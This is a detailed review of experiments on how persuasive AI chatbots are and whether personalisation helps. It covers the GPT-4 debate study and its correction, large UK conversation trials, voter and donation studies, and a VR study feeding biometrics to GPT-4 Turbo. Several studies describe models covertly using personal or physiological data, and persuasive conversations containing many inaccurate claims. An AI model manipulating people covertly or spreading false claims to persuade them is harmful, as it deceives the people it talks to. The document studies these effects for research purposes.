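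The lower-bound argument is reasonable as a warning about future models, but it doesn't imply that the advantage of personalisation will grow, since stronger models also write better generic messages. In a second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people chose between human-made ads and ads from newer models, including GPT-5, that were not tailored to anyone, and preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. In the older experiment, which used personality-tailored ads, people preferred GPT-3.5's ads only 51.1% of the time. The newer ads included pictures and the experiments differed in other ways, so the figures don't directly measure progress. They do show that models can write strong ads without knowing anything about the reader.

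Teeny still thinks demographic information may be too broad to be very useful, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). The article also reports a warning that too much personalisation could backfire if people find it creepy. It describes better results for individualised messages as the common theme of the research, but this overlooks both GPT-4 experiments.

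### Donation appeals and exercise messages

Two experiments from 2026 used newer models and compared tailored messages with untailored ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people a bonus of 10 cents that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity's appeal was a short Twitter-style post. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

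In the first study, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, the average personalised post received 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus and the average generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The charities were competing for the same bonus, so personalisation may have moved money between them without making anyone more generous.

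The second result is weak evidence about GPT-4.5's skill at tailoring, because it combines posts by people and posts by the model. The researchers reused the model's posts from the first study, but the human posts were new. Ordinary Americans wrote them, tailoring the personalised ones to people like themselves. Readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts 4.94.

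Wrong personalisation did more damage. Readers rated GPT-4.5's posts only 4.55 when the posts were tailored to someone else. The first study found a similar drop, and its participants also gave a smaller share of their donations to wrongly personalised posts than to correctly personalised ones. A wrong profile hardly affected the ratings of posts written by people, perhaps because human writers tailored less heavily.

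In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) tested messages encouraging people to exercise. Ninety people described five moments from the past week, including where they were, their mood and the weather. GPT-4o then wrote messages for those moments, some using the person's personality scores and some not. Adding the scores made no detectable difference to how people rated the messages. All the messages drew on the person's situation, so the experiment measured what personality adds to a message already tailored to that situation.

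People who received a larger share of personality-matched messages rated their messages higher overall, with a gap of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between the quarter of people with the smallest shares and the quarter with the largest. Hofer and colleagues suggest that matching may build rapport over many messages. But they did not assign these shares at random. The shares depended on when the model sent messages, so the people with larger shares may just have been easier to please. The shares also ranged only from 40% to 57%.

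### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Traits | Compared with | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first six experiments | Personality, values, politics | Messages for other people | Ratings, stated spending | Often |
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Personality | Generic ads | Ratings, stated spending | For Rome, not for sneakers |
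| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well-matched ads | Ratings | Slightly |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness, neuroticism | Other readers of the same ad | Ratings | For openness only |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, politics | Generic and wrongly tailored messages | Opinion | Not against generic |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, politics | Generic messages | Change of opinion | No clear benefit |
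| Caffier and colleagues | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Generic and wrongly tailored posts | Donations, ratings | Donations in one study of two |
| Hofer and colleagues | Personality | Messages without personality data | Ratings | Not for single messages |

The positive findings come mostly from studies that asked people to rate how persuasive a message was, while the null findings on politics come from studies that measured people's opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message often goes with being persuaded by it, but that making people like it more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

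Simchon and colleagues defend ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and measures of attitudes or intentions. This means ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those measures.

In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. Matched messages got better ratings, but they did not detectably raise what people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

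Still, this cannot be the whole explanation. Personalising the exercise messages did not improve their ratings either, and in the second donation study personalisation raised donations even though personalised and generic posts received similar ratings.

**Personality and demographics.** Teeny and Matz's explanation fits the earliest studies, in which tailoring to personality worked but tailoring to demographics didn't, better than it fits the later ones. Tailoring individual exercise messages to personality had no detectable added effect, and demographic tailoring was associated with higher donations in one study. Matz and colleagues also found that liberals and conservatives preferred climate speeches matched to their politics, but GPT-4 tailored messages to political ideology, among other traits, without success. When Tappin and colleagues chose among finished video ads, party affiliation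 alone was enough for targeting to help.

None of these experiments gave the same model personality data for some readers and demographic data for others, with a generic message for comparison. The claim that tailoring to psychological traits works better than tailoring to demographics is therefore plausible but untested.

**The comparison message** explains more of the disagreement. In the GPT-4 experiment's results for NATO, correctly tailored messages moved people 4.66 points more than wrongly tailored ones but 2.75 points less than generic ones, and both gaps were statistically significant. If the researchers had left out the generic message, as many of the personality experiments did, they would have reported a clear success for microtargeting.

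GPT-4.5's donation posts show a similar pattern. Correctly personalised posts received almost the same ratings as generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts received lower ratings. By those ratings, tailoring would not have been worth the effort even with perfectly accurate profiles. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from most of their experiments whether matching helps or mismatching hurts.

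Their Rome ads are the main exception, because they beat generic ads. But for the generic ads, they asked the model only for a short ad, and each person saw one of five results at random. In the political experiments, the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert in persuasion even when it had no information about the reader. Testing the five generic ads and using the best one might have closed some of the gap. Ads for Rome may also be easier to tailor than ads for a shoe, since a weekend there can include museums for one person and nightclubs for another.

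Some newer research does not compare tailored persuasive messages with untailored ones. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the only untailored texts are the neutral ones given to the control group, so the experiment cannot show how much personalisation contributed to persuasion.

Sample size matters mainly for interpreting the null results. Small experiments can exaggerate an effect, and the donation result may be partly luck. But chance is unlikely to explain 20 significant results out of 33, or the small matching effects that Simchon and colleagues found with hundreds of people in each study.

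The large experiments make it unlikely that demographic tailoring by GPT-4 has a big average benefit, but even they could have missed a small one. In the two-group example in the previous section, a profile that is right 70% of the time adds 0.4 points, which is well within the range consistent with the GPT-4 results. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 61,000 readers per message for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce that number, but these experiments would still be too small.

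### What one message cannot show

People in these experiments were paid to read every message. A personalised ad might work mainly by getting the right person's attention, and that advantage disappears when everyone has to read the ad. On the other hand, most of the tailoring relied on accurate answers people had just given about themselves. An advertiser who guesses someone's personality from her browsing would make more mistakes, and the donation study suggests that a wrong guess can be worse than no guess.

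The political experiments measured opinions immediately after people read the message, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted. The experiments in this section also do not show whether persuasion harmed anyone. A person willing to pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome might enjoy the trip or regret the expense. GPT-4's digital privacy messages argued against stronger privacy rights and moved people 6 to 8 points towards that position, but the experiment did not test whether they would keep that view after hearing the other side.

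A single message also can't adapt to the reader's replies. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, people who had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 changed their views about as much as people who read one message. But when GPT-4 argued directly in those conversations, it also had the participants' personal details, so the experiments had no untailored version of the same conversation for comparison.

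## The GPT-4 debate experiment and its correction

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, held live debates between people and GPT-4, with and without giving it personal data about its opponent, and compared them with debates between two people. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human when it had a few facts about its opponent, and many readers concluded that those facts were the reason. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error, and the experiment no longer establishes that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

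### How the debates worked

The researchers recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation in a survey. Software then paired them at random with GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute written debate. Half of the opponents, human or AI, received this information about the person they were debating.

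The researchers grouped 30 topics into three sets of ten by how strong people's opinions on them tended to be. A participant's opponent was either a human or GPT-4, and either had personal information about the participant or did not. Combined with the three sets of topics, this made 12 conditions. The researchers ran 50 debates in each, or 600 in total.

Before learning which side they would argue, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. The software then assigned sides at random. Participants had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's and three to conclude. They then rated their agreement again. In the personalised debates, GPT-4's instructions were to "astutely use" information about its opponent and never to mention it.

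To measure persuasion, the researchers recoded every score so that a higher number meant more agreement with the opponent's side. If a participant argued against the proposition, her opponent argued for it, so her score stayed the same. If she argued for it, the researchers subtracted her score from 6. For example, if a woman argues for uniforms and her agreement drops from 4 to 3, her recoded score rises from 2 to 3, a one-point move towards her opponent's side.

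### What the debates found

The researchers estimated the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, taking account of the participant's opinion beforehand. The baseline is a human opponent without personal data:

| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
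| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the baseline. The data did not detectably help human debaters, who had four minutes to read it, work out how to use it, and write.

Opinions moved little, despite the 81.2% increase in the odds. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint covering the first 820 participants, gives the average changes on the five-point scale. People who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards their opponent, while those who debated a human who had no personal data about them moved 0.22 points away. On a scale of 0 to 100, these changes are about 3.5 and 5.5 points.

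Opinions also hardened, on average, in the other two conditions. More than half of the gap between personalised GPT-4 and the human baseline comes from people who debated a human and moved away from their opponent's position. Salvi and colleagues suggest that opinions hardened partly because people wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's, and so persuaded themselves.

### What "64.4% of the time" means

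Salvi and colleagues also express the main result as a percentage of comparisons between two people who started with the same opinion, one of whom debated personalised GPT-4 and the other a human. When the two end up with different scores, the one who debated GPT-4 will be the more persuaded about 64.4% of the time. This percentage comes from the odds ratio of 1.812, which means odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 divided by 2.812.

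That figure leaves out ties, which are common when there are only five possible answers. If 40% of the pairs tied, for instance, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39% of all pairs and the human in about 21%.

Public accounts soon left out the ties. Salvi told the news site PsyPost that GPT-4 could be more persuasive than real people "about 64% of the time" (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*). eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* carried a headline saying that AI wins 64% of online arguments, although the article mentions "debates with clear results". The debates had no winners or losers, because GPT-4 had no opinion to change and the researchers compared how far different people's opinions moved after debating different opponents.

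A press release from the journal's publisher, Springer Nature, appears in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* It gives the figure as 64% of the time in one place, again without mentioning ties, and as "64.4% more persuasive" in another. The second version makes no sense as a measure of how far people moved, because people who debated humans moved away from their opponents on average.

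### The correction

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. To measure the effect of personal data on GPT-4's persuasiveness, the researchers had to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. In the 2025 article, they reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a P-value of 0.04, and concluded that GPT-4's microtargeting "strongly outperforms both non-personalized GPT-4 and human-based microtargeting". They had reported the same P-value in the preprint.

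On 3 September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2026) to their analysis, which had used the wrong comparison group. With the correct group, personalised GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds of persuading people than plain GPT-4, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P-value of 0.07. They now write that they "cannot conclusively establish from this comparison alone that personalization confers an additional advantage".

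The corrected estimate still suggests a benefit from personalisation. Personalised GPT-4 would beat plain GPT-4 in about 60% of untied comparisons, but the interval runs from 49% to 69%, so personalisation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the inconclusive result to the small number of debates, and a calculation supports this explanation. If the true benefit were 48.7%, an experiment with 150 debates for each kind of opponent would find a significant difference less than half the time. It would need about 350 debates for each kind to have an 80% chance of finding one. The researchers did not use a statistical calculation to choose their sample size.

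Even without the wrong P-value, readers of the original table could make the same mistake. GPT-4 differed significantly from humans only when it had personal data, but this does not show that the data made it more persuasive, because one result can be significant and another not when the difference between them is due to chance. The interval for GPT-4 without personal data reaches +77.3%, almost as high as the estimate for GPT-4 with it.

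After the correction, personalised GPT-4 still has an advantage over ordinary human debaters. The researchers also kept their claim that GPT-4 used personal information "more effectively than humans", which is harder to support because it requires GPT-4 to have gained more from the information than people did. The estimates point that way, with odds up 48.7% for GPT-4 and down 15.7% for humans, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P-value of about 0.05 for the difference. The researchers also left a later sentence out of their listed corrections, and the article still describes personalised debates as "significantly more effective" than debates with plain GPT-4.

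The researchers had compared the style of GPT-4's texts with and without personal data and found no meaningful difference. They suggested that GPT-4 had chosen different issues to raise. Salvi gave Dolan an example from a debate on universal basic income, which GPT-4 presented to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. When tailoring works, it may work this way. After the correction, it is also possible that the texts looked alike because the personal data made little difference. That would fit with Argyle and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 gave different readers much the same argument in different words.

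### How 81.2% became the effect of personalisation

The 81.2% figure changes two things at once: GPT-4 replaces a human, and the opponent gains personal data. The two steps multiply:

1.219 (GPT-4 instead of a human) × 1.487 (adding personal data) ≈ 1.812

Neither step is statistically significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't establish how much each contributes to the total, although the estimated contribution of the personal data is larger.

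The October 2026 preprint *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* treats the whole 81.2% as the effect of personalisation. It describes the figure as an increase "compared to a persuader operating without personalization data", which is true but misleading, since that persuader was a human. To plan their own experiment, the researchers converted the odds ratio into an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations and calculated that they needed about 731 participants. The same conversion gives 0.22 for the corrected comparison.

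The researchers recruited 835 people, who read either neutral texts or arguments that GPT-4 had tailored to their personal details. The tailored arguments changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did. The researchers wrote that they could not reproduce an increase in persuasiveness of over 80% from personalisation. Their experiment could not have tested for one, because it had no untailored arguments and no human persuader, and people read texts instead of debating.

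Other researchers have made similar mistakes. Caffier and colleagues listed the debate preprint among studies in which readers found personalised content more persuasive than generic content, but the preprint measured changes in opinion, not how persuasive readers found the arguments. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) contrasts the debate result with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study in which personalisation added little. The two results need not conflict, since the debate result compares GPT-4 with people, while the larger study's result compares personalised AI with unpersonalised AI.

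Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* reported that GPT-4 becomes even more persuasive when it knows your age, job and politics. That was a fair summary of the research article as published in 2025, but the researchers have since withdrawn the evidence for it. *Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, says that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about them, and that wording is still accurate.

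### Other limits of the experiment

Human opponents often had to defend positions they did not hold, which may have made them less convincing. Salvi and colleagues found that opponents' own opinions had no significant effect on how persuasive they were. When the researchers kept only opponents who agreed with the side they argued, personalised GPT-4 was still more persuasive than humans, with odds 122.8% higher. That sample was small, and the confidence interval runs from +6.2% to +367.3%.

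Assigning sides at random also affects what counts as persuasion. A participant who likes school uniforms might have to argue against them while his opponent argues for them. If he ends up liking uniforms even more, he counts as persuaded by his opponent. The results therefore mix people who moved away from their original view with people who returned to it or became surer of it.

GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences per turn, while the human debaters wrote more. The experiment may therefore have understated GPT-4's general persuasiveness, and the limit left little room to develop an argument for a particular person. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models can tailor an argument.

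On the topics with the strongest opinions, personalised GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant (+64.2%, interval −14.7% to +216.1%). Dolan connects this to earlier research in which people with strong views were harder to sway. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the estimate is not far below the overall 81.2% and rests on a third of the debates. In the researchers' originally planned analysis, which left out human debaters who had personal data, the advantage was significant for all three sets of topics.

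The sets are also odd, because the preprint lists abortion and the death penalty among the topics with weak opinions and school uniforms among those with strong ones. Salvi and colleagues had sorted the topics by how far a separate group of paid raters, 20 per topic, stood from the neutral answer. They report in the preprint that these groupings matched the strength of the debaters' own opinions very poorly.

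About three in four people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, while people who debated another human did no better than chance. Those who believed they were facing an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position. This correlation has at least two possible explanations. People may find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or good arguments may have led them to think their opponent was an AI. After adjusting for these beliefs, personalised GPT-4's advantage falls from 81.2% to 70.2%, which is still statistically significant. We can learn less from the experiment about covert campaigns, in which most people might not suspect that an AI is writing to them.

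The researchers asked for opinions straight after the debate and did not follow up, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted even a day. Participants also did not vote or spend money as a result of being persuaded, so the experiment did not measure harm. Salvi later led a shopping experiment in which people had something to lose.

The human opponents were ordinary participants, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that future comparisons include experts such as campaigners and trained debaters. David Losada, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), questioned whether a real persuader could obtain facts such as a person's ethnicity and political affiliation.

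### Why the researchers are still concerned

Salvi and colleagues argue that the result is worrying because GPT-4 had only six facts about each opponent and very simple instructions for using them. They expect stronger effects from a persuader who knows someone's personality and moral values, writes better instructions or trains a model specially for the task. In *AI's new power of persuasion*, published by EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place, co-author Robert West imagined connecting a language model to people's Facebook likes and called the result "Cambridge Analytica on steroids".

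The correction considerably weakens the argument that GPT-4 might be more persuasive if it had more facts about its opponent. The experiment has not established that the six facts it was given helped, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit from sixty. In their correction, the researchers still call the effect "particularly remarkable", but they advise caution about attributing it only to personalisation.

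A better reason for concern is that models can persuade people at scale, even without personalisation. A model from 2023, writing a sentence or two at a time, could out-argue ordinary people when it had a little information about them, and may have done about as well without it. A model can also hold thousands of online conversations at once, while a person needs time for each. Salvi told Dolan that bots might one day target undecided voters in this way, though he also said there was no evidence that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections.

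If GPT-4's advantage comes mostly from its general ability to argue, keeping personal data from chatbots would do little to reduce it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, reported a recommendation that platforms and regulators monitor language models in sensitive persuasive settings and limit their use there if necessary. This would apply whether or not a model has personal data about the user.

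## Large experiments with persuasive conversations

The GPT-4 experiment had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to show whether personal data made the model more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, had enough conversations to detect even a small benefit. In its three studies, 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times, many of them more than once.

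Each participant received one of 707 political positions, rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. Most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them to agree. The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average. Participants then rated the position again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

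Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved them 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 3 points more. That advantage may not last, since a month later people who had talked to GPT-4o were still 3.2 points away from the control group, and people who had only read its message were 3.0 away.

### What personalisation added

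The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first study, they added the person's rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In the second, they also trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine further details, such as age, education and party.

The third method used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the most promising one. In the personalised version, the reward model also received the personal details.

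Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people 8.5 points, so personalisation made them about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any study. The researchers conclude that people probably differ little in which arguments move them, and tailoring depends on such differences.

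### What the larger percentages mean

The article also reports that post-training increased models' persuasive effect by up to 51% and that prompting increased it by up to 27%. Post-training is any training a model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text, and the researchers also use the term to cover the reward model.

The 51% increase from the reward model was measured on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. It moved people 5.9 points without the reward model and 9.0 with it. The 27% increase came from a change of instructions. Models told only "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6.

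| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, small Llama model | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, average of two Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (forecast) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Personalisation, all methods | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

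Comparing the 51% with the 5% exaggerates the difference, because the 51% is the best result for a single model and the 5% is an average over many. On commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the reward model increased persuasiveness only slightly more than personalisation did. Developers' own post-training can matter much more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

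Two of the eight instructions in the experiment involved a kind of tailoring. In one, the model was to connect the position to the listener's moral values, and in the other, it was to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers note that people might carry out these strategies better than language models do.

### Information density

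The researchers attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The reward model also increased both claims and persuasion in the Llama models, and had a smaller effect on both in the commercial ones. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the experimental conditions produced.

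The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is suggestive, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or keep to the subject better, and either could make it more persuasive. The correlation is also very uncertain because it compares only eight instructions. The estimate is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

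### More persuasive and less accurate

A version of GPT-4o with web search then checked 466,769 claims, scoring each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. It gave 81% of them more than 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Accuracy was lower in many of the conditions that persuaded best:

- When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
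- That version was more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
- The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of solid ones and starts making false claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged.

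The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation. Such conversations moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They also contained more inaccurate claims, nearly seven (30% of 22.5 claims) compared with about one (16% of 5.6) in the average conversation.

If people believe those claims, they end up knowing less about the world, which counts as harm under the measured-loss test. The experiment recorded people's political opinions but not their factual beliefs, so the size of this harm is unknown.

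### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates. They ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant had a conversation of three to five rounds with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

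The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video ads usually do. Supporters of Donald Trump and of Kamala Harris both moved towards the opposing candidate after talking to a model that argued for that candidate. Another experiment found that conversations also affected support for a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

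Facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' personalities (Nature Asia, 2025). In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. The models had explicit instructions to be truthful, so a campaign cannot make its chatbot truthful just by telling it to be.

*Personalized to Persuade* describes four experiments that show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalisation. In three of them, the chatbot tailored its answers to participants' stated political preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth added a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and personalisation was ineffective in this comparison.

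The first analysis could mislead because the conversations it compared differed in more than personalisation. A chatbot can personalise more when someone talks openly about what matters to them, and people who talk openly may be easier to persuade. To separate the effect of personalisation from that of openness, a study has to randomly assign some people to a chatbot that doesn't personalise.

### AI against expert persuaders

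If information density is what makes chatbots persuasive, they should beat people mainly by writing more in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about ten UK policies. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

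| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not clearly make them more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

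The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers shortened and delayed its replies. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With its replies limited to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. This is stronger evidence for the role of information density than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly.

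However, the restriction changed the conversations in other ways besides the number of claims. People enjoyed them less and felt less understood, though their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far. The AI was still a highly skilled persuader without its advantage in speed, doing as well as some of the world's best debaters after coaching.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by providing information. They did not test personalisation, and they describe no step that gave a model personal data about the other person. AI can therefore beat expert persuaders without a profile of the person, although it could still respond to what people told it.

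In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. The donations are real behaviour, but they provide little evidence about harm, since many donors would presumably be happy to have given a few pence more to a children's charity.

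Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment did not give detectably more if they had talked to Claude.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and an AI has little opportunity to use its speed when it can send only one short text.

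The results also varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The meta-analysis cannot show whether personalisation helps, because only one of the 12 comparisons involved it (the debates in which GPT-4 had personal data).

### Is personalisation weak, or do these experiments understate it?

The simplest reading is that personalisation does little to increase persuasion. The 2025 experiments tested three methods of personalisation on a very large sample, and the average benefit was almost certainly below 1 point. The voter experiments, on a different kind of question, found no benefit once they included a proper comparison.

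Information density may explain why tailoring adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making more claims may raise the chance that a person hears one that appeals to them. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of swaying a particular listener. Someone who hears 12 claims then has a 72% chance of hearing at least one that works, and someone who hears 37 has a 98% chance. If tailoring doubled each claim's chance to 20%, these figures would rise to 93% and almost 100%. Tailoring would help a persuader who makes few claims a lot, but would hardly help one who makes many, because those claims already cover nearly everything the listener might care about.

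This explanation implies that tailoring should help most in short messages, but GPT-4's tailored messages of about 200 words did no better than generic ones. Hackenburg and colleagues list two other explanations that their data cannot rule out. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The other interpretation is that the experiments understate the effect of personalisation because the "non-personalised" chatbot was also adapting to the person. In the first 2025 study, the personalised model started with the participant's rating and explanation, but the other model could get much the same information from the participant's first reply. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of having this information at the start instead of a minute later, which is probably much smaller than the benefit of having it at all.

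Adapting to replies may account for some of the 3-point gap between GPT-4o's conversations and its single messages. But a conversation also leaves room for more claims, so the gap does not measure the effect of adapting alone. In tests with simulated clients, Han and colleagues found that ratings of how well the persuader personalised its arguments stopped rising sooner than ratings of how far it moved the client, so longer conversations do not necessarily become more personal.

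The 2025 results give this reading some support. In the second study, a personalised reward model added 0.8 to 1.0 points in each of three comparisons. In the three comparisons without a reward model, personalisation changed the result by −0.2 to 0.3 points. These estimates are imprecise, and it is easy to find patterns in six numbers after the fact. Still, it makes sense that a system trained on thousands of past conversations would use personal data better than a model that only has the data in its instructions.

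Better data might also make models more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, tested information that people do not choose to reveal. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the model received these measurements after every turn and was told to guess the person's state of mind and adjust its tone without mentioning the data. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

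Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Over the whole session, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards its position. That would be about 9.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, more than twenty times the benefit of personalisation in the 2025 experiments.

The study had only 24 people and the interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so an effect this large needs to be confirmed in a much bigger study. The two chatbots also differed in more than the measurements, since only the one that received them was instructed to guess the person's state of mind. With the measurements, GPT-4 Turbo asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have been more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. The researchers could have checked this by giving the model somebody else's heart rate.

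The first reading fits a political campaign better. A campaign usually has a few facts about each voter and at most a few minutes of their attention, which is close to what the 2025 experiments tested. In those experiments, the benefit of personal data was about half a point. They provide much less evidence about an assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year. Such an assistant may have information about what the person fears, whom they trust and which arguments have worked on them before, and the person may have come to trust it.

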